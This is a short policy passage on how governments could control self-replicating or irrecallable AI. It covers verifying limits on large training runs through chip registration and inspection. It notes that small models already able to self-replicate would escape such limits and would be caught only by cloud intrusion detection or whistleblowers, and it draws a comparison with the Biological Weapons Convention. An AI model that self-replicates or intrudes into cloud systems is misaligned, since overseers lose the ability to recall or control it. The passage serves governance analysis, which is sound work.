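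Governments could therefore probably verify a limit on very large training runs if they were willing to register chips and admit inspectors. Such a limit would slow the development of more capable replicators, since the skills needed to self-replicate usually appear first in large models. It would do little about the small models that already have these skills. For those, governments would have to rely on cloud companies noticing intruders, on incident reports and on whistleblowers.

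Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention and left verification for later. It still has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. Governments might be tempted to take the same approach to a ban on self-replicating or irrecallable AI.
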